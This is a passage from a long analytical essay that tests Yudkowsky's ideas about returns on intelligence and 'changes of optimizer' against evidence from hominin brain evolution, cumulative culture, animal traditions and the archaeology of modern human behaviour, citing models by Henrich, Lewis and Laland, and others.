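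He also argues that if returns had fallen sharply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up. Chimpanzees, for instance, might have acquired a simple language without grammar while hominins were still developing a complex one. This is weaker evidence, since chimpanzees may never have been under much selection for language.

### Was selection steady?

In 2008 Yudkowsky assumed roughly constant selection pressure on the hominin line. By 2013 he thought that selection on brains had "almost certainly" increased, because brains are much more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions. In that case, a steady pace of improvement would mean falling returns, since each gain would have needed more selection than the last.

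He replies that returns cannot have fallen very far. By the replacement formula, a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through 500,000 people and has only about a 6% chance of surviving its early generations. If the advantage of each improvement to the brain had shrunk a thousandfold, most improvements would never have spread, and the brain would have stopped evolving.

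This sets a minimum on each mutation's reproductive benefit, but not on how much it improves thinking. When people compete for mates or status, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large reward. Yudkowsky accepts that runaway sexual selection could work this way, but regards diminishing returns overall as a "baroque" reading of the evidence. His own reason for thinking that selection increased makes that reading look less far-fetched. If hominins increasingly competed with one another through their brains, this would also have increased the reward for small advantages.

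His better reply is that the parts of a complex design have to evolve in order. If mutation B helps only where mutation A is already common, B cannot spread until A has, however many unrelated mutations are spreading at the same time. This limits how much complex new machinery even intense selection can build in a few hundred thousand generations. It would also explain why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

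Gingerich found that most short-term changes in brain size cancelled out. Unless those fluctuations are mainly measurement error, this is another reason the time between two fossils is a poor measure of how strongly selection favoured better brains in between.

### Volume, ability and the lineage that succeeded

Brain volume is a poor measure of ability, and Yudkowsky relies on it reluctantly. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the algorithms, because selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so enlargement alone would not have taken so long. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that. Larger animals also tend to have larger brains, and *Homo erectus* had a larger body than *Australopithecus*. Without a scale of ability,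 nobody can say whether the step to *Homo sapiens* was a bigger improvement than the step before it.

There is also a selection effect, because people can only look back on a lineage that reached human intelligence, and that lineage might have been unusually lucky. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, however much the locks differed in difficulty. An even pace in the successful lineage may therefore not indicate how hard each step was.

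He answers that hominins arose too quickly to have been one of these improbable steps. If evolution had to complete several such steps in about four billion years, each should have taken hundreds of millions of years. With five steps, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years is about 0.6%.

But this assumes that the lifetime of the planet is the only deadline, and lineages also die out. If many lineages began the climb and each had only a few million years before extinction, the one that succeeded would have done so quickly and at a fairly even pace, however small its chances. Nobody knows how many lineages began it.

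The hominin record is good evidence against the extreme position, because evolution did not need a hundredfold larger brain, or exponentially more time, to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. This is some reason to doubt that better thinking always comes to require prohibitive resources, at least below the human level. The record is consistent with both steady and moderately falling returns, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it shows rising ones. Tools and campfires are harder to interpret, because hominins could learn to make them from one another, so a group's skills could improve while its members' brains stayed the same.

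## Language and cumulative culture

People learn from one another, so each generation starts with most of what the last one knew, adds a little and passes it on. Anthropologists call the result cumulative culture, meaning skills and knowledge beyond what one person could invent. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials.

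Some researchers think humans pulled ahead of other apes mainly by copying one another more accurately, and only slightly, if at all, by being cleverer as individuals. The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes what is special about human thinking to people learning through others and working with them, and Tomasello (2007) denies that the difference is "more individual brainpower". He says, in a passage MacLean (2016) quotes, that without culture a person's cognitive skills would not differ very much from those of other great apes.

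Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson supplied much of the mathematics of cultural evolution in the 1980s by treating culture as a second system of inheritance, with its own variation and selection. Boyd's collaborator Joseph Henrich made the case for cumulative culture to general readers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local people lived there comfortably, partly on cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate nardoo too, but apparently left out steps that remove a toxin from it, and both died. The local recipe had taken generations to work out, and the explorers could not replace it with their own intelligence.

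MacLean separates what culture has done for human thinking from how humans became so cultural. Even if culture explains nearly everything humans can now do, something about human brains must have made people better at acquiring it.

### How accuracy limits what can accumulate

Transmission fidelity is how accurately a skill passes from one person to the next. It limits culture in much the same way as the error threshold limits genomes. Suppose a skill has k steps, a learner gets each step right with probability f, and nobody can work out a missing step. A learner then acquires the whole skill with probability f^k. If each expert has three learners on average, the skill survives only if

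3 × f^k > 1

The longest skill that can survive has 21 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 109 steps at 99%. The calculation underestimates the limit in real life, because a learner whose boat sinks will usually notice and try again, but it shows how a modest gain in accuracy can allow much more complicated skills.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group's culture without modelling its individual members. The group starts with two of the ten simple traits it can invent from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another of the ten, combines two traits it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear. The loss rate stands in for fidelity, because earlier work by Magnus Enquist and colleagues had shown that traits last much longer when people copy them more accurately.

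Culture accumulated only if losses made up half of all events or fewer, and it became much richer as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cultural richness. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification 10%, while the rate of new invention had no significant effect. (These figures overlap because the four rates had to add up to one.)

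The threshold at one half is close to simple arithmetic, since nearly every event adds or removes one trait and the total grows when gains outnumber losses. At a loss rate of 0.4, the group gains about 0.2 traits per event, or roughly 1,000 over the whole run. The simulation is more informative about where new traits come from. Combination and modification mattered far more than new invention, although the model does not allow an inventor to create something complex from nothing. Lewis and Laland also ran a version in which the four rates could vary independently. Loss still mattered most, but modification had a larger effect than combination.

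In one version of the model, events also happened faster as the number of traits grew. With a loss rate of 0.4 and frequent combination and modification of traits, the number of traits grew exponentially. With the same loss rate but more new invention instead, growth levelled off. The exponential growth needed no change in how the group found or kept ideas, so it is an example of acceleration without a change of optimizer.

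Lewis and Laland point out that nobody had measured transmission fidelity in different species, so it is unclear which animals fall below the threshold. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a model in which brains and social learning evolve together, and suggests why few species would cross the threshold. If social learning was already widespread at the start, large brains and more social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 85%. Fidelity had to be close to 100% if animals mostly learned for themselves at the start, which is more plausible, because copying brings little benefit when others in the group know nothing worth copying.

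### Henrich's model of skill and population

A large group can tolerate less accurate copying, because some of its many learners will do unusually well. Henrich turned this idea into an equation. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount a, but the results have a spread, b, and occasionally someone surpasses the expert through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies that person.

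Henrich draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average is 0.577b above its peak, and the best of N learners is about b ln N above the average. In each generation, average skill therefore changes by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The average skill level rises only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577). For a fairly hard skill with a/b = 8, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. It is about 620 if a/b is 7 and about 4,550 if a/b is 9.

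Population size enters the model only through its logarithm, as in Desai and Fisher's formula for large bacterial populations. Lowering a/b by one therefore helps as much as having 2.7 times as many learners, so better copying can make up for a much smaller population. But the spread of results is useful too, because all improvement in the model comes from learners who do something different. If everyone copied perfectly, a and b would both be zero and skill would never change. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that copying with some trial and error may preserve a behaviour more reliably than precise imitation, because real environments vary.

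Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 about 7,000 years ago to 15:1 about 3,000 years later, and then bone tools disappeared. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of the 4,000 Tasmanians were potential learners of any one skill.

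For a skill with a/b = 8, the formula gives a gain of 0.9b per generation among 4,000 learners and a loss of 0.7b among 800. A skill with a/b = 7 would keep improving even in the smaller group. This fits the stone tools, which became slightly better while the bone tools disappeared.

### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model linking population size to skill and the Tasmanian example. They argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that a larger population does not raise skill if everyone learns only from parents or copies the most common behaviour. They add that bone points are the only artifact archaeologists know Tasmanians stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians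 went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, both of which take more skill.

Henrich has the stronger argument about learning from parents. His 2004 paper already included a version of the model in which only a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. This multiplies the formula by p, so change is slower but the threshold stays the same. The link with population disappears only if p is zero. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* with evidence that people in small societies first learn from their parents and then update their skills by learning from more successful people.

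The critics have a strong point about Tasmania, which the reply leaves for a separate paper. Tasmanians may never have had many of the things on Henrich's list of losses. Even the end of fishing is uncertain, because one archaeologist suggested that the fish bones at a key site came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that never developing such tools would be equally puzzling, since the people of Tierra del Fuego had bows, nets and fishing spears in a colder place. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

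Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two supported the link with population, and both covered societies that grew food or fished. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. The results for hunter-gatherers are mostly negative, and risk predicts their toolkits better than population size does.

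Henrich and colleagues respond that these tests used census figures, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares information, including people in neighbouring groups. The objection is reasonable, since Henrich's 2004 paper defines population size this way, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure how much contact groups have. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory experiments, reports that skills build up more readily in larger or partly connected groups. Population size therefore plausibly influences culture but does not reliably explain particular toolkits. The effect of copying fidelity depends much less on this dispute, because groups of any size lose skills when they copy poorly.

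### What children and apes do differently

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether young humans are cleverer in general or mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as finding hidden objects and comparing quantities, the children and chimpanzees each got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%.

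The equal scores on physical problems partly reflect the age of the children tested. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, so adults may still reason about objects better than chimpanzees do. The study does show that children are far ahead in social skills before any schooling, at an age when they have no general lead, though the apes may have been at a disadvantage because they had to learn from humans.

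In 2012, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children aged three and four, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages (*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*). Each stage had to be solved before the next, and the rewards improved with each stage. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and four more had reached the second. After 53 hours, no capuchin had reached the last stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached it within two and a half hours. The children who did best had received the most help from others, through spoken instruction, imitation and shared rewards.

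This association does not establish that a child working alone would have failed. If a child could open the box unaided, the experiment would show how quickly a solution spreads through a group, but not that culture took the group beyond individual ability. A later re-examination by researchers including Lewis Dean, first author on the original study, is subtitled "case not closed".

### Stone flakes and a wheel

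Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested the effect of language more directly in 2015. They had 184 adults learn to strike sharp flakes from a stone core, the method behind the earliest widespread stone tools. The learners formed chains, so that each person who learned the skill then passed it on. There were five conditions:

- the learner saw only finished flakes;
- the learner watched someone make them;
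- the teacher could also adjust the learner's grip or slow down;
- the teacher could also use gestures;
- the teacher could also talk.

The researchers compared the flakes on six measures of performance. Teaching improved the results, and talking improved them most, but watching alone helped little more than examining finished flakes. But the participants had grown up with spoken instruction, so the experiment may overstate how much language would have helped early toolmakers.

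Speech without demonstration is also a poor way to teach manual skills. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people who learned to make stone tools from speech alone did worse than those who learned from gestures alone or from gestures and speech together. Simpler tasks may not even require demonstration. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments in which designs improved along a chain of people who saw only their predecessors' finished products. Teaching seemed to help most with relatively advanced skills. Some cumulative culture could therefore have existed before teaching as elaborate as ours, and long before language.

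In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked whether people have to understand an invention to improve it. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by moving weights along its four spokes. Each had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Over chains of five people, the wheels became nearly a fifth faster on average. But people at the end of a chain were no better than people at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

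In another condition, each participant also wrote the next person a theory of how the wheel worked. This improved neither speed nor understanding. Many theories covered only one of the two relevant principles, and people who inherited such a theory tended to ignore the other principle, so passing on a partial theory in words narrowed the next person's search.

### The case for individual reasoning

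The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual intelligence much more credit. In a 2010 article on the "cognitive niche", he argues that humans evolved to outwit plants and other animals by reasoning about cause and effect. Hunters infer from faint tracks where an animal has gone, and they set traps that its ancestors never encountered. In his view, language and cooperation evolved alongside this reasoning because people can share knowledge without losing it. Pinker has also objected to treating ideas like genes, because genes change through blind errors, whereas people improve ideas on purpose and through mental effort.

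Henrich's model allows for some reasoning of this kind. He accepts that individual learning could make the typical learner better than the expert when a skill is simple. He thinks this is rare for skills such as making canoes or medicines, because people make the obvious improvements within a few generations and only difficult ones remain. Derex's wheel experiment supports him, but the wheel has only four weights to move, so people can improve it by trial and error without much insight. The experiment does not show that people could arrive at a bow the same way.

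The two sides disagree less than they appear to. *Escaping optimization traps* (Winters, 2019) found in a simulation that individual innovation starts cumulative culture and transmission within the group sustains it over long periods. The growth of the hominin brain favours Pinker less clearly than it seems to, because *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* links larger brains to learning from others as well as to learning alone. The evidence for accurate copying shows that human achievements far exceed what individual intelligence would produce alone, but not that a chimpanzee-like mind with better copying would have achieved the same.

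### Culture in other animals

Many animals have socially learned traditions, and some of these improve, although until recently researchers often described cumulative culture as uniquely human. When people reintroduced cranes and hoofed mammals to areas where the old migration routes had been lost, the routes gradually returned and became straighter over generations, according to *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning*. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) notes that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex.

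In a 2024 experiment, Alice Bridges and colleagues tested whether bumblebees could learn from others what they did not discover alone. They gave the bees a box that opened only if a bee pushed one tab and then another, with no reward for the first push. Colonies without a trained bee never opened it in trials of up to 24 days. The researchers had to add a temporary reward at the first step to train demonstrators. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator.

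Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues set a similar problem for 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

In both cases, humans supplied the original invention, so the experiments show that animals can learn a skill they could not discover themselves, but not that they build on such skills over generations. Evidence from the wild points towards some accumulation. In a third study from 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared chimpanzee genes and behaviours across Africa and found that genetically linked populations also tended to share the most complex tool sets. Females, which move between communities, may have carried these techniques. Discover's *Why humans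 stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* reported a compatible view from the primatologist Victoria Horner, who said of the puzzle-box study that cumulative culture in other species would be extremely rare but that the data did not prove it was absent in chimpanzees.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission can explain why human culture is so powerful, because neither is unique to humans. They compare human culture with animal traditions and with other ways that parents affect offspring without changing their genes. Some of these are accurate and accumulate, but they reach a limit. Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture can keep accumulating because the range of things people can pass on is unlimited. Morgan has suggested that other animals may find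 it hard to imagine long sequences of actions with smaller goals along the way.

If they are right, Lewis and Laland's simulation leaves out the main human advantage. In the simulation, a group can combine any two traits that share no starting component and can modify any trait it has, so a group that copies accurately enough will keep accumulating traits. Real animals may copy well and still run out of combinations they can think of. Accurate copying would then be necessary but not sufficient for human culture, and the missing part would lie in individual minds, as Pinker would expect.

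### Whether language changed the optimizer

Even if the optimizer is an individual human brain and language is better storage for what it finds, this storage counts as a change of optimizer because it lets a search continue for thousands of years instead of starting again with each birth. Animal brains lack such storage on Yudkowsky's account. In Henrich's equation, a better way of teaching can turn a steady decline in skill into a steady rise just by lowering a, the loss in copying.

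Language probably also changed how people generate and test improvements. Someone can propose a tool that does not yet exist, and others can point out a flaw before anyone builds it. A person can report a failure so that nobody has to repeat it, whereas a finished tool carries no record of the versions that did not work. Two people who have each solved part of a problem can also combine their solutions, much as sex combines mutations from separate lineages. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models groups that come into contact and produce new inventions by combining what each already knows.

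There is less evidence for these further effects than for better copying. The stone-flaking experiments measured how well people passed on a known skill, not how quickly they improved it. In Derex's experiment, participants searched no better when they could write to one another. No experiment has compared cultures with and without language over enough generations to show which invents faster.

Animal traditions and the experiments with finished products show that some cultural accumulation does not need language. The change of optimizer therefore began with social learning accurate enough to preserve small improvements. Language greatly extended this learning by letting people pass on almost anything they could think of. It is hard to tell from archaeology how much language sped up invention, partly because speech leaves no fossils and researchers disagree about when it began.

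## The long gap between modern anatomy and modern behaviour

Researchers can date skulls and artifacts, but speech leaves no remains. The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. Art, ornaments and elaborate toolkits became a lasting part of the archaeological record much later, in many regions only after 50,000 years ago. Yudkowsky counts the human brain with language as a new kind of optimizer. Testing whether it began a faster epoch requires knowing when it arrived, which is hard to establish because of the long gap between modern anatomy and modern behaviour.

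### Modern bodies

The earliest fossils with a mixture of archaic and modern features come from opposite ends of Africa. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives their ages as about 315,000 years at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, 259,000 at Florisbad in South Africa and 233,000 at Omo Kibish in Ethiopia. The Omo date is a minimum because it comes from a layer of volcanic ash above the fossils, which *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* matched to a major eruption. It replaces an earlier estimate of 197,000 years. The lineage is much older. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026) describes fossils from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, that seem to belong near its root.

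Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues also compared four possible starting points for the species by simulating how populations spread, shrank and mixed. A population already spread across Africa had a probability of 52%, against 26% for a southern origin, 21% for a northern one and 1% for an eastern one. The lead is modest, but a widespread population fits the scattered fossils better than a single birthplace does.

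Brains reached modern size before they reached modern shape. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz studied casts of the inside of 20 *Homo sapiens* skulls from different periods. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago, but the early brains were longer and less rounded. They gradually became rounder and reached their present shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A 2014 review, *Functional craniology and brain evolution*, had treated the round braincase as a distinct feature of our species with no known intermediate forms.

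### Modern behaviour

Archaeologists use the term behavioural modernity for abilities that all living peoples share and that earlier humans may have lacked, such as using symbols, speaking a full language and planning far ahead. They cannot observe these abilities in the past, so they look for a list of traits in the ground. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, include these:

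- art and body decoration, such as shell beads and ochre (a natural red or yellow pigment);
- small, systematically produced stone blades;
- tools and ritual objects of bone, antler and ivory;
- grinding stones;
- better hunting gear, such as spear throwers, bows and nets;
- raw materials carried over long distances;
- musical instruments, such as bone pipes.

Most of these traits appeared fairly quickly in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic. Many had appeared in Africa long before. Powell and colleagues cite barbed bone points from Katanda in central Africa, about 90,000 years old, and abstract engravings and shell ornaments from Blombos Cave in South Africa, about 75,000 years old. The traits largely disappeared from Africa between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and returned for good from about 40,000 years ago. Everyone lived by hunting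 and gathering until farming began about 11,000 years ago.

### A late mutation

The archaeologist Richard Klein holds that a genetic change to the brain about 50,000 years ago produced modern behaviour. In a passage that Stone Pages quotes, he argues that the new behaviours formed a package that "significantly enhanced human fitness". Such a late genetic change would explain why people with modern skeletons lived for so long without leaving much art.

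The mutation would have had to spread very fast. By the replacement formula given earlier, even a variant with a 5% advantage needs about 11,000 years to spread through a well-mixed population of a million, and people were not well mixed. As Powell and colleagues point out, they had already begun to settle other continents, so the mutation would have had to reach them there too.

Ancient DNA makes it harder to explain modern behaviour by a late mutation. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced 28 people who lived in South Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. They estimate that these people's ancestors separated from other humans between 310,000 and 240,000 years ago. They found no sign that genes from eastern or western Africa reached the far south between about 150,000 and 1,300 years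 ago. A late mutation that every living population inherited would therefore need a route that the genomes do not show. If the mutation was very useful, it could have arrived with too few migrants to detect, or it could have started in the south and spread outwards.

Nobody has found the mutation either. Researchers once had a candidate, but it turned up in Neanderthal DNA too, according to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*.

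### Gradual assembly in Africa

In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) reject the idea of a sudden "human revolution" 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. They argue that Africans developed modern behaviours piece by piece, at sites far apart in space and time, and that people later carried them to other continents. Klein also thinks modern behaviour began in Africa, so the dispute is mainly about how early and how suddenly it began.

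Several later finds support McBrearty and Brooks. *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift Date to >279,000 Years Ago* describes the oldest known weapons of this type. It also describes three skulls from Herto, Ethiopia, from which people carefully removed the flesh at least 154,000 years ago, and notes that early modern humans in the region used volcanic glass from as far as 289 km away. *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* (2026) dates the common use of shell ornaments in northern Africa, southern Africa and the Levant to between 100,000 and 80,000 years ago, with older ones from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco. People at these distant sites chose similar shells and wore them in similar ways.

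According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Klein required claims of this kind to rest on large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. Standardized beads from several regions largely meet this standard. Ochre is weaker evidence because people also used it for practical purposes. *Unveiling the multifunctional use of ochre in the Middle Stone Age* (2025) identifies pieces from Blombos used as tools for reworking stone edges.

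Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will renewed the case for gradual change in their 2023 paper *The revolution that still isn't*, which they discuss in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will*. They argue that symbols, varied technologies and wide social networks accumulated over a long period.

Some elements of modern behaviour are older than our species or also appear in other species. People were collecting ochre in Africa and Europe at least 400,000 years ago, according to *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* (2025), which describes this as a slow development involving several human species. Neanderthals also left perforated beads and burials. *An initial report of circa 241,000- to 335,000-year-old rock engravings* (2025) attributes engravings in a South African cave to *Homo naledi*, a species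 with a brain about a third the size of ours. Other researchers dispute that claim, but the case for gradual change does not depend on it.

### Population density

Powell and colleagues explain the gap without assuming any change in the brain. They adapted Henrich's model, in which a skill improves only if enough people try to copy the best practitioner. They placed 100 groups on a simulated landscape and let people migrate between groups. Skills built up further where groups were denser or people migrated more. Above about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, so contact between groups mattered more than the total number of people. When one half of the landscape was ten times as dense as the other, people in the denser half kept a higher average skill for all 100 generations, although anyone could cross the boundary.

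They then estimated past populations from mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Europe had an effective population of about 2,900 at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic. (The effective population is a genetic measure, usually far smaller than a headcount.) This is about one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Powell and colleagues took it as the density that modern behaviour requires and calculated when other regions reached it:

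| Region | Reached the density (years ago) | Modern traits in the archaeological record (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45,000 (sets the threshold) | 45,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 101,000 | from about 90,000, with a long interruption |
| Middle East and North Africa | 40,000 | about 45,000 in western Asia |
| Southern Asia | 52,000 | about 30,000 |
| Northern and central Asia | 40,000 | about 22,000 for the full set |

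The African date is the model's main success. The two Asian dates are about 20,000 years too early, which Powell and colleagues attribute to either errors in the DNA estimates or a lack of contact between groups. The threshold is also very uncertain, since the 95% interval for Europe's effective population runs from 280 to nearly 16,000. The Moroccan and Levantine beads are at least 40,000 years older than the date when that region supposedly became dense enough.

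The model is also hard to reconcile with the disappearance of modern traits in southern Africa. The 2009 DNA estimates showed no fall in population when the traits disappeared, although the climate was getting worse. The newer genomes do show a decline, which Jakobsson and colleagues estimate began around 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. But the population kept falling until about 20,000 years ago, and the traits had reappeared 20,000 years before that.

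Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues found that their reconstructed populations matched most of the major archaeological events they listed, but they stress that the match does not show what caused the events. Vaesen and colleagues, who dispute Henrich's account of Tasmania, also reject this use of his model. Population density is therefore a plausible reason why skills appeared and vanished in some places, but a poor predictor of when they did.

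### How old language must be

Another possibility is that people had modern brains but acquired language late. Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, use genetics to estimate the latest date by which the capacity for language could have evolved. All living peoples have full languages with much the same basic structure. If the capacity had evolved after human populations first split, some populations should lack it or have something very different. The earliest split separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues use 15 genetic studies to date it to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000, so the capacity must be at least that old.

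Some researchers suggest that language triggered the widespread modern behaviour of about 100,000 years ago. The genetic argument does not establish this, because it only sets a latest date for the capacity for language. The linguist Riny Huybregts has proposed that people had this capacity long before they used it to communicate. Other researchers treat the Blombos engravings as signs of language, so they cannot also use the engravings as independent evidence that language caused such behaviour.

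The date may be far too recent. If the division happened 310,000 to 240,000 years ago, as Jakobsson and colleagues estimate, then by the same reasoning the capacity for language is about as old as the first *Homo sapiens* fossils. This reasoning assumes that the capacity neither evolved twice nor spread between populations after they separated. The lack of detectable migration into the far south makes later spread less likely but doesn't rule it out.

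### What time has destroyed

Part of the gap may exist because some evidence of modern behaviour has not survived. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) examined the belongings of three present-day African forager groups. Their minds are as modern as anyone's, but they own few things and make many of them from perishable materials, so their possessions would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. Tools for preparing food and working materials are more likely to survive. An archaeologist who dug up one of their camps in 50,000 years could easily conclude that its inhabitants had no art.

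The archaeologist Steven Mithen disagrees. In a passage that Stibbard-Hawkes quotes, he finds it unlikely that people expressed symbols in tattoos or sand paintings without ever using bone and stone. Forager groups alive today differ greatly in the materials they use, which weakens his objection.

Decay alone should thin out the record steadily with age, but in southern Africa the traits are present 75,000 years ago, mostly absent 60,000 years ago and present again later. Changes in population or fashion, or gaps in excavation, must explain that pattern. Archaeologists have also explored much of Africa less thoroughly than Europe, which makes the contrast between the two look sharper than it was.

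### Stone tools too complex for one inventor

Stone does not decay, which makes it a better basis for comparing very old periods. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) asked when toolmaking became more complex than individuals could manage without learning from earlier generations. They broke each toolmaking method into distinct techniques, called procedural units, and recorded which of 33 possible techniques appeared in published descriptions from 100 archaeological sites (*A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*). Making a 2.6-million-year-old sharp flake from Ethiopia took only three techniques, according to Scientific American.

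For comparison, they used tools made by other primates, by people with no experience of stoneworking, and by random flaking. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

| Period | Techniques per tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6, within the comparison range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7, slightly above it in places |
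| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The maximum number of techniques rose by one between the first two periods and by eleven after that. Hafting (fixing stone blades to handles) and regular use of fire also appeared in the later period. Paige and Perreault infer that people were relying on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, perhaps before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

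The exact date depends on the comparison range. A beginner in an experiment has a few hours or days to practise, but an early toolmaker had a lifetime, so some methods just above the range may not have needed cumulative culture. A method with 18 techniques is much harder to explain by extra practice. Sampling also affects the date, because a period with more excavated sites is more likely to include an unusually complex tool.

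### When the optimizer changed

If the optimizer changed with modern anatomy, about 300,000 years ago, culture sped up only long afterwards. Ornaments became widespread about 200,000 years later, and the European Upper Palaeolithic began more than 250,000 years later. Yudkowsky could reply that sparse populations held culture back, much as low oxygen may have held back large animals long after sex evolved. If so, the new brain was only one of several conditions for the speed-up, and population growth explains its timing better than the brain does.

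If the optimizer changed only when behaviour did, about 50,000 years ago, the main evidence that minds changed then is the burst of new artifacts. Skeletons show no sudden break at that time, and no one has identified a suitable mutation. But the same burst cannot also confirm that changes of optimizer cause bursts, because the claim would then be true by definition and no archaeological discovery could count against it.

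Breaking this circle requires evidence that doesn't depend on the speed of cultural change. The best candidate is the rounding of the brain, which can be seen in skulls and overlaps in time with the spread of ornaments. But nobody knows whether a rounder brain thinks better, and Neanderthals wore beads without having rounder brains. The genetic argument about language is also independent of artifacts, but newer dates for the deepest division between human populations push the capacity for language back towards 300,000 years ago, which brings back the long delay before modern behaviour.

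The evidence favours gradual change, with gains and losses in different regions. Tools became too complex for one person to invent alone well before our species appeared. Stone-tipped weapons, pigments, ornaments and engravings appeared at widely separated times, and some later disappeared. A late mutation is the weakest explanation. Population density, contact between groups, language and the decay of artefacts may each account for part of the pattern. This conclusion could change, because the African record is patchy and Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues note that no ancient African genome is older than 15,000 years.

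On this reading, no single transition marks the start of a faster epoch. Yudkowsky can still compare the two ends of the process, and the stone tools suggest that complexity grew faster after 600,000 years ago. The tools also partly avoid the circularity, because a tool that no individual could invent is evidence of learning across generations, however quickly it appeared. But that date puts the start of the faster period some 300,000 years before the first *Homo sapiens* fossils, and makes the cause look more like a slow improvement, across more than one species, in how people learned from one another than like a new kind of brain.

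## Farming, writing and organised science

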